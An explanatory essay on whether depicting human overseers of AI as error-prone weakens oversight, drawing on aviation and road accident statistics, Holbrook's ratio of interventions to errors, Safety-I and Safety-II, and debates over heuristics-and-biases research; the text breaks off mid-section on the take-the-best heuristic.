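# Does portraying human overseers as error-prone undermine meaningful oversight of AI?

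## What the claim says and how it can be tested

Human oversight of artificial intelligence (AI) means assigning people to monitor an AI system and to correct, stop or overrule it. Examples include a radiologist who checks a diagnostic tool's findings and a welfare officer who can reverse an automated decision about benefits. Many governments now rely on such people as a safeguard, as does the European Union in its AI Act. Much of the research on overseers is about how they fail. They tire, trust the machine too readily, and may judge the same case differently. Researchers disagree about how these findings affect oversight when designers and lawmakers use them.

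*The Unintended Consequences of Focusing on Human Error*, an aviation paper by NASA researchers Holbrook and Null, states the worry most plainly. They argue that designs meant to protect a system from "error-prone" people can remove those people's ability to intervene. Designers want to base their work on data, but most of the available data on human performance concern failure, even though pilots deal with aircraft malfunctions on about a fifth of normal flights. Holbrook and Null reason that designers who work from such data will treat people mainly as a source of failure, and may restrict their role before anyone has studied what they contribute. The paper does not test this argument. It asks cognitive scientists to develop laboratory methods for studying how people adapt and succeed.

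The argument is compatible with the fact that people err. A finding that overseers miss a certain share of a system's mistakes on a certain task may well be correct. An error-focused portrayal, by contrast, describes overseers mainly in terms of their mistakes and says little about what they get right. Every sentence in it can be true, because the fault lies in which facts are selected. Holbrook (2021), in *How Safety Thinking Impacts Safety Learning*, treats this as a sampling problem. An analyst who studies an unrepresentative sample of human performance may attribute to the people a result that came from how the sample was chosen.

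### The four links

Spelled out, the claim is a chain of causal steps.

1. Selective evidence produces the error-focused portrayal.
2. The portrayal influences how companies design systems and how governments write rules.
3. Those designs and rules weaken the human check.
4. Outcomes get worse as a result.

Holbrook described a similar chain in safety management, in which the way an organisation thinks about safety affects the data it collects, the data affect what it learns, and what it learns affects its policies. Each step is plausible but needs its own evidence.

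Showing that selective evidence produces the portrayal of overseers as error-prone would require two findings. The records designers consult must include overseers' errors but omit cases where overseers prevented harm, and people who see a fuller record must think better of overseers. If the fuller record looked just as bad, the claim would fail. Investigators open an accident file only after something has gone wrong, so these files seldom include successes. In an experiment on AI advice, researchers can score every trial, including those with good decisions. Missing successes then cannot explain a poor result, though an unrepresentative task still might.

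Showing that this portrayal affects design requires different evidence. The best evidence would be a document in which designers cite human error as their reason for removing a control, along with a comparable product whose designers had a higher opinion of the operator and kept it. Holbrook and Null point to a 2016 white paper in which Uber, arguing for pilotless air taxis, presented full machine autonomy as the safest state to aim for. This is only suggestive, because Uber would also save on wages by removing pilots, whatever it thought of their reliability.

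Among policymakers, the prevailing view may even be that human overseers are reliable. Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, surveyed 41 policy documents from around the world and found that they rest on an unexamined assumption that people can oversee algorithms effectively. Rules that rely so heavily on overseers are very unlikely to have come from too low an opinion of them.

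Researchers can test whether a design change weakens human oversight by checking, before and after it, whether overseers see the evidence, whether they have a control that works, and how many of the system's errors they catch. If they catch as many as before or more, the claimed link between the portrayal and weaker oversight fails. A decline alone would not be enough to support the claim, because heavier workloads or a manager's output targets can ruin oversight regardless of how overseers are portrayed.

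Testing whether outcomes get worse also requires comparing operations in which people kept the power to override the system with similar operations in which they lost it. An override is a human decision to replace or block what the system recommended or was about to do. The comparison has to count the harm that bad overrides cause as well as the harm that good ones prevent. The last link could fail even if the first three hold, because taking the power away would improve results if people had been overruling the system mostly when it was right.

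### The opposing view

Critics of human oversight policies draw on much the same research but have almost the opposite concern. Green argues that people cannot reliably do what these policies require, so the policies make flawed algorithms look acceptable. An agency adopts a faulty tool because a front-line employee is supposed to catch its mistakes. If the employee misses them, the agency and the vendor can shift the blame to that employee. On this view, portraying overseers as reliable is dangerous because it falsely reassures everyone who depends on their checks. Green would require agencies to justify an algorithm in writing, produce evidence that any proposed form of oversight works, and obtain public review and approval before using it.

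The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which supervises how EU institutions handle personal data, makes a similar argument. Its *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) lists over-optimistic assumptions about overseers, such as that they know what to do and have the authority to do it, and warns that organisations which accept these uncritically will build inadequate safeguards. Acknowledging human limits also puts pressure on a system's developers. If a system needs frequent human intervention to avoid harm, the EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) says an organisation should deal with the risks before putting it into production.

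An account of human error can also show where overseers need help. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue that long use of AI agents, programs that carry out tasks of many steps with little human direction, wears down the abilities that oversight needs. Lisanne Bainbridge raised a similar concern about automation in 1983. Mitchell and colleagues conclude that developers and employers should support the overseer, and they propose measures for specific failures. Because people drift towards an answer they have already seen, the overseer would record a view before seeing the agent's. Because attention fades, employers would enforce breaks and plant known errors in the agent's output to check whether the overseer still finds them. Mitchell and colleagues drew most of these measures from earlier research and did not test them in combination, and they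 concede that users may dislike systems that curb over-reliance. Still, they responded to evidence of overseers' failures by calling for a stronger human role. If designers commonly did the same, the claim would fail at its second link.

The same defence applies in AI safety research. *Confirmation bias* (2025) concerns scalable oversight, the search for supervision methods that keep working as AI systems become more capable. It treats human cognitive biases as an important reason to doubt whether these methods will succeed, since evaluators who believe a system knows more than they do are more likely to defer to it when they should not. A researcher who left out these biases to avoid disparaging evaluators would risk building a method that fails without anyone noticing.

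So the two sides can agree on how often people err but disagree about whether institutions, on hearing this, repair the overseer's role or shrink it. Resolving that disagreement requires evidence about how designers and legislators respond, not just error rates.

### What overseers do and how a review can end

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) divides oversight into monitoring and intervention. Monitoring means watching the system's operation or outputs for signs of trouble. Intervention can mean correcting a single output, stopping the system, or taking over the task when the system fails or reaches the limit of its competence. An overseer must recognise a wrong answer to correct it, but needs an up-to-date grasp of the whole situation to take over. In *Challenges of Human Oversight* (Langer, Dachselt and colleagues, 2025), a report on a research seminar, the legal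 scholar Anne Lauber-Rönsberg also distinguishes human approval of an output ("in the loop") from monitoring with the possibility of stepping in ("on the loop").

In an example from Gaube and colleagues, a radiologist reviews the findings of a tool that checks head scans for bleeding. The tool can be right or wrong, and the radiologist can keep its finding or change it, so there are four possible results.

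| | Radiologist changes the finding | Radiologist keeps the finding |
|---|---|---|
| Tool is wrong | Error caught: the tool missed a bleed and the radiologist reports it | Error missed: the bleed goes unreported |
| Tool is right | Right output wrongly changed: the radiologist dismisses a real bleed that the tool found | Right output kept: the correct finding stands |

Two rates summarise the table. The catch rate is the share of the system's wrong outputs that the overseer corrects, and the false-override rate is the share of its right outputs that the overseer wrongly changes. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) concludes that any test of people working with AI must measure both whether they catch errors and whether they leave correct output alone. Both measures are needed because an overseer who rejected every output would never let an error through but would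 be useless.

Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, add a distinction from signal detection theory, the study of how people distinguish signals from noise. Sensitivity is how well a person can tell wrong outputs from right ones. Response bias is how readily the person reports an error, given the same evidence. Someone who becomes more willing to report errors without gaining sensitivity will catch more errors but also reject more correct outputs.

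*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports an experiment in which this happened. The AI's advice was right on 75% of trials. Participants overrode wrong advice on 9.7% of all trials and correct advice on 20.8%, which means they caught about 39% of the errors and rejected about 28% of the correct advice. They were right about 64% of the time, but would have been right 75% of the time if they had accepted all the advice. In one of the four conditions they caught 43.8% of the errors and rejected 32.2% of the correct advice. In another, the figures were 35.4% and 22.6%. The conditions changed how often participants followed the AI but did not make them better at telling good advice from bad. A weaker human check would have improved outcomes here, which contradicts the last link of the claim. However, the result comes from one task and one level of system accuracy, and an overseer who has facts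 the system lacks is in a different position.

The table also doesn't show why a person kept or changed an output. Researchers can learn more when the person decides first and sees the advice afterwards. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) sets out a scheme for such cases that defines over-reliance as giving up a correct first judgement for wrong advice. But when the first judgement and the advice agree, researchers can't tell whether the person relied on the machine.

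### Bias, noise and automation bias

Bias is consistent error in one direction. A teacher who marks down every essay in untidy handwriting is biased. Noise is unwanted scatter among judgements that ought to agree, as when the same teacher would give an essay a B on Monday and a D on Friday. Noise can be detected only by comparing several judgements of the same case. The EDPS checklist includes a similar step, in which organisations document how often their operators agree and disagree. Adding a second marker will expose noise but does little against a bias that both markers share.

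Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated cue, or the absence of one, instead of checking other evidence. A driver shows it by following satellite navigation past a "road closed" sign. When people review a system's outputs, it lowers the share of errors they catch. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) note in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* that it is especially likely when a system works reliably, because it is then rational to attend to other tasks. Some of what researchers record as a human defect is thus a sensible habit that fails on the rare occasions when the system is wrong. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) warn in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* that measures against automation bias may lead overseers to trust the system too little and overrule correct outputs.

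### What makes oversight meaningful

The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) considers oversight meaningful when a person's active involvement improves the quality of decisions and is more than a procedural formality. Nominal oversight is a human check that formally exists but could rarely change the outcome. To provide a meaningful check, an overseer needs knowledge, access to evidence, authority and time. For example, a radiologist who reviews an AI tool's scores for brain scans must understand both the scans and how the tool tends to go wrong, see the scan as well as the score, be able to make corrections that take effect, and have enough time to examine each scan.

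Sterz and colleagues treat authority as part of causal power, the ability to make a relevant difference, and they exclude "pseudo-options", such as a stop button that does not work. They place knowledge and evidence under epistemic access. Time pressure can reduce both causal power and epistemic access, since an overseer may fail to understand a warning in a few seconds or to reach the button in a split second. The paper also requires self-control, meaning that the overseer can stay attentive, and fitting intentions, meaning that the overseer wants to reduce the risk. The job shapes both of these. In one of the paper's examples, supervising a fleet of autonomous vehicles is so uneventful that a normal person's mind is bound to wander.

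In Polish employment offices, the human check on an algorithm lacked several of these conditions at once. Between 2014 and 2019 the offices used an algorithm to sort job seekers into three categories, and client advisers had the formal power to overrule it. The EDPS describes excessive workloads, insufficient training and a lack of clear guidance on when to override, and says that managers in some offices discouraged or prohibited overrides. A low catch rate among those advisers would mostly reflect these working conditions and would be little evidence of poor judgement. Citing it as evidence of human weakness would add to the error-focused portrayal without good grounds.

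An auditor can inspect some of these conditions directly. The EDPS checklist covers whether operators have a maximum workload per shift, can easily reach the override controls, and may halt the whole system without fear of reprisal. Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025) caution in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* that an organisation can satisfy a checklist while its oversight remains ineffective. They describe an alternative: a trial in which overseers monitor a system for a set period while researchers record whether the overseers detect the faulty outputs and override them correctly. Such trials are expensive, and a result from a hospital may not hold in a hiring department.

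## How accident statistics count operator error but not operator success

Much of the evidence that people are the unreliable part of a system comes from accident investigations, and the most quoted figure comes from aviation. In *The Unintended Consequences of Focusing on Human Error*, Holbrook and Null cite studies that implicate human error in up to 80% of aviation accidents. The conclusions a designer can draw from this figure depend on how investigators attribute accidents to error and on what pilots did during the many flights that nobody investigated.

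### How an investigation arrives at "human error"

An investigator works backwards from the crash and has to stop somewhere, because every event had earlier causes. Holbrook, Stewart and colleagues (2019), in *Human Performance Contributions to Safety in Commercial Aviation*, note that analysts may trace causes back only until their resources run out. Investigators may be tempted to stop at the last thing the pilot did, because it is close to the accident and everyone can see afterwards what the pilot should have done. Suppose an autopilot disconnects and the pilot then lets the aircraft stall. "Pilot error" is a true description, but the airline may also have given its pilots little practice in flying by hand, or the display may have barely shown the disconnection. An investigator who is satisfied with "pilot error" has less reason to look for these other causes.

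Such causes often accompany pilot error. A panel of US regulators, airlines, aircraft makers and pilots' representatives reviewed accident reports for the *Report of the PARC/CAST Flight Deck Automation WG* (2013). Investigators had identified an error in flying the aircraft by hand in over 60% of them. The same accidents also tended to involve problems such as inadequate training, poor crew coordination and automation whose behaviour was not apparent to the pilots. The panel added that investigators do not consistently consider factors that originate with the airline, so its counts of these may be too low.

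In 1947 the psychologists Paul Fitts and Richard Jones showed how cockpit design could contribute to mistakes labelled operator error. They used interviews and written reports to gather details of 460 errors in operating aircraft controls, as The Mobility Forum's *How Psychologists Helped Make Today's Planes Safer* (2022) recounts. About half were substitutions, in which a pilot meant to move one control and moved another. In the B-25 bomber the throttles were on the left of the control stand and the propeller levers in the middle, while in the C-47 transport the positions were reversed. A pilot who changed aircraft could therefore make a mistake that was predictable from comparing the two cockpits. A companion report, *Psychological Aspects of Instrument Display* (1947), analysed 270 errors in reading instruments to find better ways of designing them.

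Fitts and Jones collected only failures, with no count of how often pilots had moved the same levers correctly. Yet they used their data to argue for better cockpits, with the pilot still in charge, because they asked which features of the cockpit made a mistake likely. Error data do not by themselves lead designers to remove the human operator. *Fitts and Jones' Analysis of Pilot Error* (1989) applied their categories to cars and computers and found that people made very similar control errors with both.

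James Reason, a British psychologist, generalised the point in *Human error: models and management*, a 2000 article in the *British Medical Journal*. In what he called the person approach, an accident happens because someone was forgetful, inattentive or careless, and the remedy is discipline, retraining or another written procedure. In the system approach, even the best people make mistakes, so investigators ask why the defences around them failed. Some of the causes will be decisions that managers or designers made years earlier. Holbrook and Null quote one of Reason's earlier books as an example of safety science becoming the study of error prevention. But in the 2000 article Reason also describes people's ability to adapt to changing events as one of a system's most important safeguards.

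The system approach also counts the errors of designers and managers, which makes it hard to find an accident without human error. NASA researcher Immanuel Barshi (2023) disputes the claim in the title of his talk, *People are the weak link in the system*. He attributes 100% of accidents to human limitations and 100% of successful operations to human capabilities. On this view, the 80% figure gives no reason to replace pilots with software, because fallible people would write the software.

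### The missing denominator

Even if every investigation were flawless, the 80% figure would show only the share of accidents in which human error played a part. Someone deciding whether to remove pilots needs to compare how often flights would crash with and without them, and that comparison can't be calculated from the 80% figure.

The share of accidents involving operator error doesn't show whether operators make a system safer. Suppose equipment failures would cause 1,000 crashes a year if no pilot responded. Pilots prevent 990 of these but cause 40 others by mistake. Investigators would then find pilot error in 40 of the 50 crashes that occur, or 80%, yet removing the pilots would raise the number of crashes from 50 to 1,000. With different numbers, the share could still be 80% even though removing the pilots would make flying safer.

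Holbrook and colleagues compare this gap with a problem the statistician Abraham Wald solved in the Second World War. Military planners wanted to put armour where returning aircraft had the most bullet holes. Wald advised them to armour the places without holes, because aircraft hit there had not come back. Accident investigators have the reverse problem, because they mainly see the aircraft that crashed.

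The figure usually cited for flights that land safely is that crews deal with a malfunction on 20% of them. This figure comes from Line Operations Safety Audits, in which trained observers sit in the cockpit on ordinary flights and record threats and errors. According to the PARC/CAST Flight Deck Automation Working Group, the observers also noted bad weather on almost 60% of normal flights, and only one flight in ten went as the crew had planned. The group concluded that pilots frequently reduce risk, that the aviation system relies on them to do so, and that data on these positive actions are rarely collected. It did not grade the malfunctions on normal flights by severity, so a fault that a crew cleared in a minute with a checklist counts as much as one that threatened the aircraft.

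### Holbrook's table

Holbrook (2021), in *Exploring Methods to Collect and Analyze Data on Human Contributions to Aviation Safety*, combined the two percentages with ten years of worldwide jet traffic. Barshi shows the working:

1. From 2007 to 2016, airlines made about 244 million departures and had 388 accidents. That leaves 243,999,612 flights without an accident.
2. If human error contributed to 80% of the accidents, it contributed to 310 and had no part in the other 78.
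3. If crews managed a malfunction on 20% of the flights without an accident, they did so on 48,799,922 flights.
4. Dividing 48,799,922 by 310 gives about 157,400.

| | No accident | Accident | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attributed to human intervention | 48,799,922 | 310 | 48,800,232 |
| Not attributed to human intervention | 195,199,690 | 78 | 195,199,768 |
| Total | 243,999,612 | 388 | 244,000,000 |

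Holbrook concludes that for each accident to which a pilot's mistake contributes, pilots step in to keep more than 157,000 flights safe. The figure is still cited, including by P. Barry Butler, the president of Embry-Riddle Aeronautical University, in Aviation Week's *A New Approach To Resilient Performance In Aviation Safety*. However, Butler gives the number of flights as 266 million, and a fifth of that would be 53 million, not the "nearly 49 million" in the article.

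Only 166 of the 388 accidents counted in the table meet Holbrook's own definition, which requires that the aircraft be destroyed or someone be killed. Most of the others caused substantial damage but no deaths, according to the source of the count, Boeing's *Statistical Summary of Commercial Jet Airplane Accidents* (2017). With 166 accidents and Boeing's more exact total of 245.4 million departures, the ratio would be about 369,000, which strengthens Holbrook's case.

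The 80% also comes from other studies, since Boeing did not sort its accidents by human error. Those studies gave a range of 70% to 80% for civil and military flying together, and they counted human error, whereas Holbrook's conclusion refers to pilot error. Boeing's list for 2016 includes an airliner that was struck by an aircraft under tow while waiting to taxi, and a ground worker who suffered a severe electric shock while connecting power. People may have made mistakes in both cases, but probably not the pilots. A more careful count would again tend to raise the ratio.

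The 49 million interventions are a bigger weakness, because not every intervention prevented an accident. Many of the malfunctions would have done no harm if the crew had ignored them. Pilots prevented as many accidents as their errors contributed to if about one in every 157,000 of these flights would have crashed without their intervention. The real proportion is very probably higher, but neither Holbrook nor the working group measured it, so a designer cannot use the ratio to work out how much safety pilots add. The table also leaves out the mistakes that crews made on flights that landed safely.

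The table also has no row for flights without pilots. Crews handle many malfunctions by following a checklist, and software could most easily take over this part of their work. The PARC/CAST Flight Deck Automation Working Group found that in rarer cases no checklist existed or several failures happened together, and crews had to rely on their own knowledge and experience. The main argument for keeping a pilot is the need to handle these rarer cases, which the table does not separate from the routine ones.

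Holbrook also infers from history that people were already keeping flying safe before many modern aids existed, since no year since 1967 has had more than four destroyed aircraft per million flights. But the rate has since fallen well below one per million, and Holbrook concedes that it may be impossible to separate what people contributed to this from what technology did. The working group credits part of the improvement to collision-avoidance and terrain-warning systems and part to pilots' skill in adapting to new equipment, so both sides of the argument over automation can cite the decline.

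### What NASA found when it looked for successes

In the 2019 NASA study, Holbrook and colleagues looked for the missing data on operator success by interviewing 21 airline pilots between flights. They asked each pilot to describe an unexpected event from routine work. Some described help for other crews. For example, one crew that had hit a bird announced it on the shared radio frequency, which added to their own work but warned the aircraft behind them. Many of the actions the pilots described drew on experience that no reporting system captures.

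The researchers also interviewed 12 air traffic controllers with an average of 33 years' experience. Nine said that at least once a week they made traffic decisions that no policy or procedure specified. Ten said that in every session at their position they showed "resilient performance" at least once, meaning that they adjusted to keep operations going. These self-ratings are weak evidence because the researchers had first given the controllers a presentation on resilience.

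All 12 controllers had filed safety reports, but none had focused a report on what they had done well. They regarded adapting to routine disturbances as "what they get paid to do". The forms encourage this omission. NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System had 14 categories for the type of anomaly and 17 for the main problem, but only four for what a controller did about it.

The team then looked for successes in flight recordings. They trained a machine-learning model on 1,000 flights, half of which had been flying too fast at 1,000 feet on the way down to land. The model learned to recognise the conditions that usually preceded the excess speed. The researchers searched the other flights for cases in which these danger signs appeared and then went away. In one, the crew set a lower target speed and the estimated risk dropped sharply. In another, the pilot slowed the descent. In a separate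 analysis of 980 departures from Barcelona, nearly half of the crews tested their rudder and other control surfaces at the same turn in the taxi route, though the rules left the timing to them. The researchers suspect that pilots choose a moment when they have little else to do, but acknowledge that flight recordings do not show why pilots act as they do.

This is good evidence for part of the claim's first link. The records designers consult leave out successes, and researchers can recover some of them from data airlines already hold. The study did not estimate how many accidents the crews prevented or test whether people who see the fuller record think better of pilots.

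### Uber's step from pilot error to full autonomy

The same study criticises Uber's 2016 white paper on air taxis, in which Holden and Goel set a goal of making the aircraft twice as safe as cars. Existing air-taxi flying in the United States was twice as dangerous as driving, so meeting the goal would require cutting fatalities per passenger mile by three quarters. They reported that about half of the deaths were in Alaska and resulted from pilot error, such as flying into terrain. They noted that most of the area had no radar coverage, that air traffic control did not work in real time, and that the weather often differed from the forecast.

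Their first remedies follow from this evidence. They estimated that better weather data and air traffic control in cities would make air taxis as safe as driving, and that devices that help pilots avoid the ground and other aircraft would provide much of the remaining improvement. They then predicted that such aids would evolve into full autonomy and make flying markedly safer. Holbrook and colleagues object that calling full autonomy the safest state assumes that pilots make flying less safe, when neither Uber nor NASA's own air-taxi programme had examined what pilots do to keep it safe. The objection is sound, because a device that stops a pilot from flying into a mountain removes one kind of error and leaves the pilot's other contributions in place. Full autonomy would remove those contributions too, so evidence that such devices save lives does not settle whether full autonomy would.

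### The "94% of crashes" figure

There is a similar statistic for drivers. Between 2005 and 2007, investigators for the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) examined 5,470 crashes and assigned each one a single "critical reason", meaning the immediate reason for the event that made the crash unavoidable. This was often the last failure in a chain. In a 2015 summary, NHTSA attributed the critical reason to drivers in 94% of crashes, to vehicles in about 2% and to the road or weather in another 2%. NHTSA also warned readers not to treat the critical reason as the cause of the crash or as an assignment of fault.

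Because each crash got only one critical reason, the method could not divide responsibility. If a driver took a badly marked bend too fast in the rain, the driver's speed could be the critical reason, and the percentages would then not include the bend. A town could prevent the crash by rebuilding the bend, but readers could not learn that from the 94% figure.

NHTSA's own 2016 policy on automated vehicles left out the warning when it tied 94% of crashes to human choices or errors and presented automation as a way to address them. Advocates of driverless cars repeated the figure widely, often as the share of crashes that human error causes. In January 2022 Jennifer Homendy, who chaired the National Transportation Safety Board, the federal body that investigates transport accidents, publicly urged the transport department to stop using it. She said the figure misled people and relieved everyone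 except the driver of responsibility.

In 2020, researchers at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which US insurers fund, reanalyzed crashes from the same survey. They estimated that automated cars would prevent only about a third of them if the cars' only advantages were perceiving hazards better than people and never being drowsy or drunk. To prevent most of the others, the cars would also have to put safety ahead of speed and convenience when they conflict. So even where a driver's error is the critical reason for a crash, replacing the driver does not automatically remove the danger.

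This figure also lacks a denominator. Americans drive roughly three trillion miles a year and have about six million police-recorded crashes, or one every half a million miles. The survey did not record how often drivers braked for a child or avoided someone else's mistake over those miles. A low crash rate does not prove that human drivers are safer than automated cars. That would require comparing their crash rates under similar conditions.

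### Safety-I and Safety-II

Erik Hollnagel, a Danish safety researcher, named these two approaches Safety-I and Safety-II. In Safety-I, safety means that as few things as possible go wrong. Analysts look for the causes of accidents and remove them, and they treat variation in how people work as a threat. In Safety-II, safety means that as many things as possible go right. Its supporters think this happens partly because people keep adjusting to circumstances, so they study ordinary work. Holbrook and colleagues present the two as complementary, and nobody in this debate proposes to stop investigating accidents.

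Safety-II is based on the distinction between work as its planners imagine it and work as people do it. An analysis of more than 10 million flights into 32 US airports found that only 12.4% fully complied with the published arrival routes and altitudes. Crews may have been avoiding storms, and US regulations let the pilot in command depart from the rules as far as an in-flight emergency requires. A Safety-I analyst might see the deviations as mass disobedience, but the data alone don't show which ones were sensible.

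Studying ordinary work also provides more data than studying accidents. When accidents are very rare, it can take up to six years to tell from accident figures whether a safety measure has helped, and by then thousands of other things have changed. Successes happen every day, but they are harder to interpret than accidents because a good outcome can follow a bad decision. For instance, airlines generally tell crews to climb away and try again when an approach to landing is unstable, such as when the aircraft is too fast. The PARC/CAST Flight Deck Automation Working Group found that crews did so in only 3% of such cases and landed safely in the other 97%. Counting those landings as good judgement would reward a habit that may eventually cause a fatal accident.

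Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, rejects this contrast in a 2020 paper, *Safety III*, arguing that Hollnagel's Safety-I is a caricature few safety engineers would recognise. Since the missile programmes of the 1950s, engineers have analysed hazards and designed systems to control them, rather than simply waiting for accidents and then looking for a broken part or a careless operator. Leveson agrees that investigators blame operators too readily, but disagrees that the solution is to rely on operators' ability to adapt, since this can leave them making up for bad design. In Leveson's view, designers, managers and regulators share the task of keeping a system within safe limits, and the design should give operators the flexibility they need.

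If Leveson is right about engineering practice, it is unfair to say that safety engineers as a profession regard people as a liability, and the second link of the claim needs evidence about particular designs. Even so, accident files list few of the adjustments that keep flights safe, and an engineer who wants to preserve those adjustments has to know what they are.

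## When human judgement is accurate, and what research on bias shows

The view that human judgement is unreliable comes mainly from accident files and laboratory experiments. In an experiment, researchers need a standard of correctness to score an answer as wrong, and psychologists have argued about the right standard for half a century.

### The engineers and the lawyers

In 1969 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman began a series of studies now known as the heuristics-and-biases programme. A heuristic is a simple decision rule that ignores part of the available information. Tversky and Kahneman thought that people judge probabilities with such rules, and that people's mistakes reveal which rules they use.

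*Judgment under Uncertainty* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1974) describes an experiment in which participants read short personality sketches and estimated the probability that each described an engineer. The researchers said they had picked the sketches at random from sketches of 100 engineers and lawyers. They told one group that the 100 included 70 engineers and 30 lawyers, and told another group the reverse.

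The correct answers came from Bayes' rule, a theorem about how evidence should change a probability. Before reading a sketch, the odds that the person described is an engineer are 70 to 30 in one group and 30 to 70 in the other. A given sketch should multiply both by the same factor, so the odds should stay (70/30)², or 5.44, times as high in the first group. If a sketch is twice as likely to fit an engineer as a lawyer, the right answers are 82% and 46%.

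The two groups gave almost the same answers. Without a sketch, they used the proportions correctly, one group saying 70% and the other 30%. But when they read about Dick, a married man of 30, in a sketch the researchers had written to reveal nothing about his job, both groups said 50%. Tversky and Kahneman concluded that people judge by how closely a sketch resembles their stereotype of an engineer, and neglect how many engineers there are.

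Bayes' rule gives these answers only if participants believed the sketches were drawn at random. Anyone who suspected the researchers had chosen the sketches by hand had good reason to disregard the proportions. Tversky and Kahneman also called heuristics "quite useful" in general. In *Homo Heuristicus*, Gigerenzer and Brighton (2009) object that researchers nevertheless designed virtually every experiment in the programme to show people violating a rule of logic or probability. If so, the questions over-represent situations in which human judgement fails.

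### Gigerenzer's charge of a "bias bias"

In *The Bias Bias in Behavioral Economics*, Gigerenzer (2018) accuses researchers of a "bias bias", a tendency to see systematic bias where there is only unsystematic error or no verifiable error at all.

His best example is the belief among basketball players and coaches in the "hot hand", a spell in which a player who has just scored several times is more likely to score again. In 1985 Thomas Gilovich and colleagues had 26 players at Cornell University take 100 shots each. For all but one player, they found no sign that a run of three hits made another hit more likely, and they called the belief an illusion.

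The economists Joshua Miller and Adam Sanjurjo later showed that the researchers had used the wrong benchmark. Suppose a player with no hot hand hits half of all shots and takes four. Of the 16 equally likely sequences of hits (H) and misses (M), six include a shot that follows two hits in a row. The share of those shots that are hits is:

- 100% in HHHH and MHHH
- 50% in HHHM
- 0% in HHMH, HHMM and MHHM

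The average across the six sequences is 42%. It is below 50% because each sequence counts equally, even though HHHH has two shots that follow a streak and MHHH has only one. A player who hits 50% of shots after a streak is therefore doing better than chance. When Miller and Sanjurjo reanalysed the Cornell data with the right benchmark, they found that a streak raised the hit rate by an average of 11 percentage points. The professionals had been right about a belief that researchers had cited for three decades as an example of human irrationality.

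Gigerenzer's second example is a study in which 39 students estimated how many Americans die each year from each of 41 causes. They seemed to overestimate rare causes and underestimate common ones. Gigerenzer attributes this pattern to regression toward the mean. When estimates contain random error, estimates of extreme values are on average less extreme than the values themselves. When researchers repeated the study and also predicted the true figures from the estimates, the bias appeared to reverse. The students therefore had no systematic bias, but their estimates were still often far off. Random errors also matter when deciding whether to rely on an overseer.

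Gigerenzer also argues that people can learn to avoid such errors. Given conditional probabilities, only 21% of 160 gynaecologists could work out how likely a woman with a positive mammogram was to have breast cancer. After they learned to turn the probabilities into counts of people, 87% could. Counts make the calculation easy. Suppose 10 people in 100 have a disease and nine of them test positive, as do nine of the 90 healthy people. Then half of the 18 people who test positive have the disease. The doctors' errors were serious, but training corrected most of them, so they are a better argument for training doctors than for taking the judgement away from them.

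Other findings are stronger evidence of error. Tversky and Kahneman told students that one hospital had about 45 births a day and another about 15, then asked which would have more days in a year on which over 60% of newborns were boys. The small hospital would have around 55 such days and the large one around 25, because the share of boys varies more in small samples. Of 95 students, 53 said the numbers would be about the same and only 21 chose the small hospital.

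Giving up formal standards would not help overseers either. In the 2025 blog post *Separating the whack from the chaff in critiques of decision theory*, Jessica Hullman argues that anyone who evaluates a decision assumes some standard, and that a formal one at least makes the assumptions explicit. Hullman adds that in many studies of people making decisions with AI assistance, researchers call decisions good or bad without clearly defining what the participants were supposed to achieve.

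Research on bias has sometimes been used to argue that people should have less say. In 1994 a federal jury in Alaska awarded $5.3 billion to people harmed by the Exxon Valdez oil spill. Gigerenzer recounts that Exxon quietly funded studies of mock juries and then argued on appeal that jurors are generally incapable of setting such damages. The second link of the claim needs evidence of this kind, although Exxon also had a large financial motive to challenge the jury's award.

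There is also some evidence for the first link. *Are Cognitive Biases as Important as they Seem for Data Visualization?* (Baigelenov, Shukla and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 112 papers on bias by researchers who study charts and other visual displays. It classed 71 as largely negative about human judgement, and only three gave a more balanced view. None counted as purely positive, but to qualify, a paper on bias had to mention no drawbacks at all. People who design displays for overseers may well read this literature.

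### Why ignoring information can improve a prediction

Gigerenzer's alternative is ecological rationality, the view that a decision rule is good or bad only relative to the environment in which someone uses it. The technical case for it comes from statistics. When a method learns from a sample and then predicts new cases, its expected error has three parts:

total error = (bias)² + variance + noise

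To see what they mean, imagine applying the same method to many samples from the same environment. Bias is the gap between the truth and the average of the resulting predictions. Variance measures how widely the predictions scatter around that average from one sample to the next. Noise is randomness in the outcomes that no method can predict. (Scatter among human judges, which psychologists also call noise, is closer to variance in this formula.)

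Suppose the true value is 10. A flexible method predicts 4, 10 and 16 from three different samples. Its average is right, so its bias is zero, but its variance is 24. A rigid method predicts 7, 8 and 9. Its average is too low by 2, which adds 4 to the error, but its variance is only about 0.7. The rigid method's total error is therefore about 4.7 and the flexible method's is 24, before adding the noise, which is the same for both. A forecaster with only one sample would do better, on average, with the biased method.

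Gigerenzer and Brighton demonstrate this with temperatures in an invented town. They defined the true pattern over the year as a cubic curve, took 30 observations with random error and fitted curves of varying flexibility. A quadratic curve, though too simple to match the true pattern, predicted new temperatures better than a tenth-degree polynomial. The polynomial was flexible enough to match the pattern, but it fitted the random error in each sample, which statisticians call overfitting. Larger samples reduce variance, so the advantage of a simple method tends to shrink as data accumulate.

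### Take-the-best

*Reasoning the Fast and Frugal Way* (Gigerenzer and Goldstein, 1996) proposed a heuristic called take-the-best for deciding which of two things scores higher on some measure. Suppose someone has to say which of two invented cities is larger and knows four yes-or-no facts, or cues, about each, such as whether it has a top-division football team. A cue's validity is the share of pairs in which it correctly identifies the larger city, counting only pairs in which the cities differ on that cue. If only one city has a team in 50 pairs, and that city is larger in 45 of them, the cue's validity is 90%.

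| Cue | Validity | Aldorf | Belstadt |
|---|---|---|---|
| National capital | 100% | No | No |
| Top-division football team | 90% | Yes | No |
| University | 75% | No | Yes |
| International airport | 70% | No | Yes |

The heuristic has three rules:

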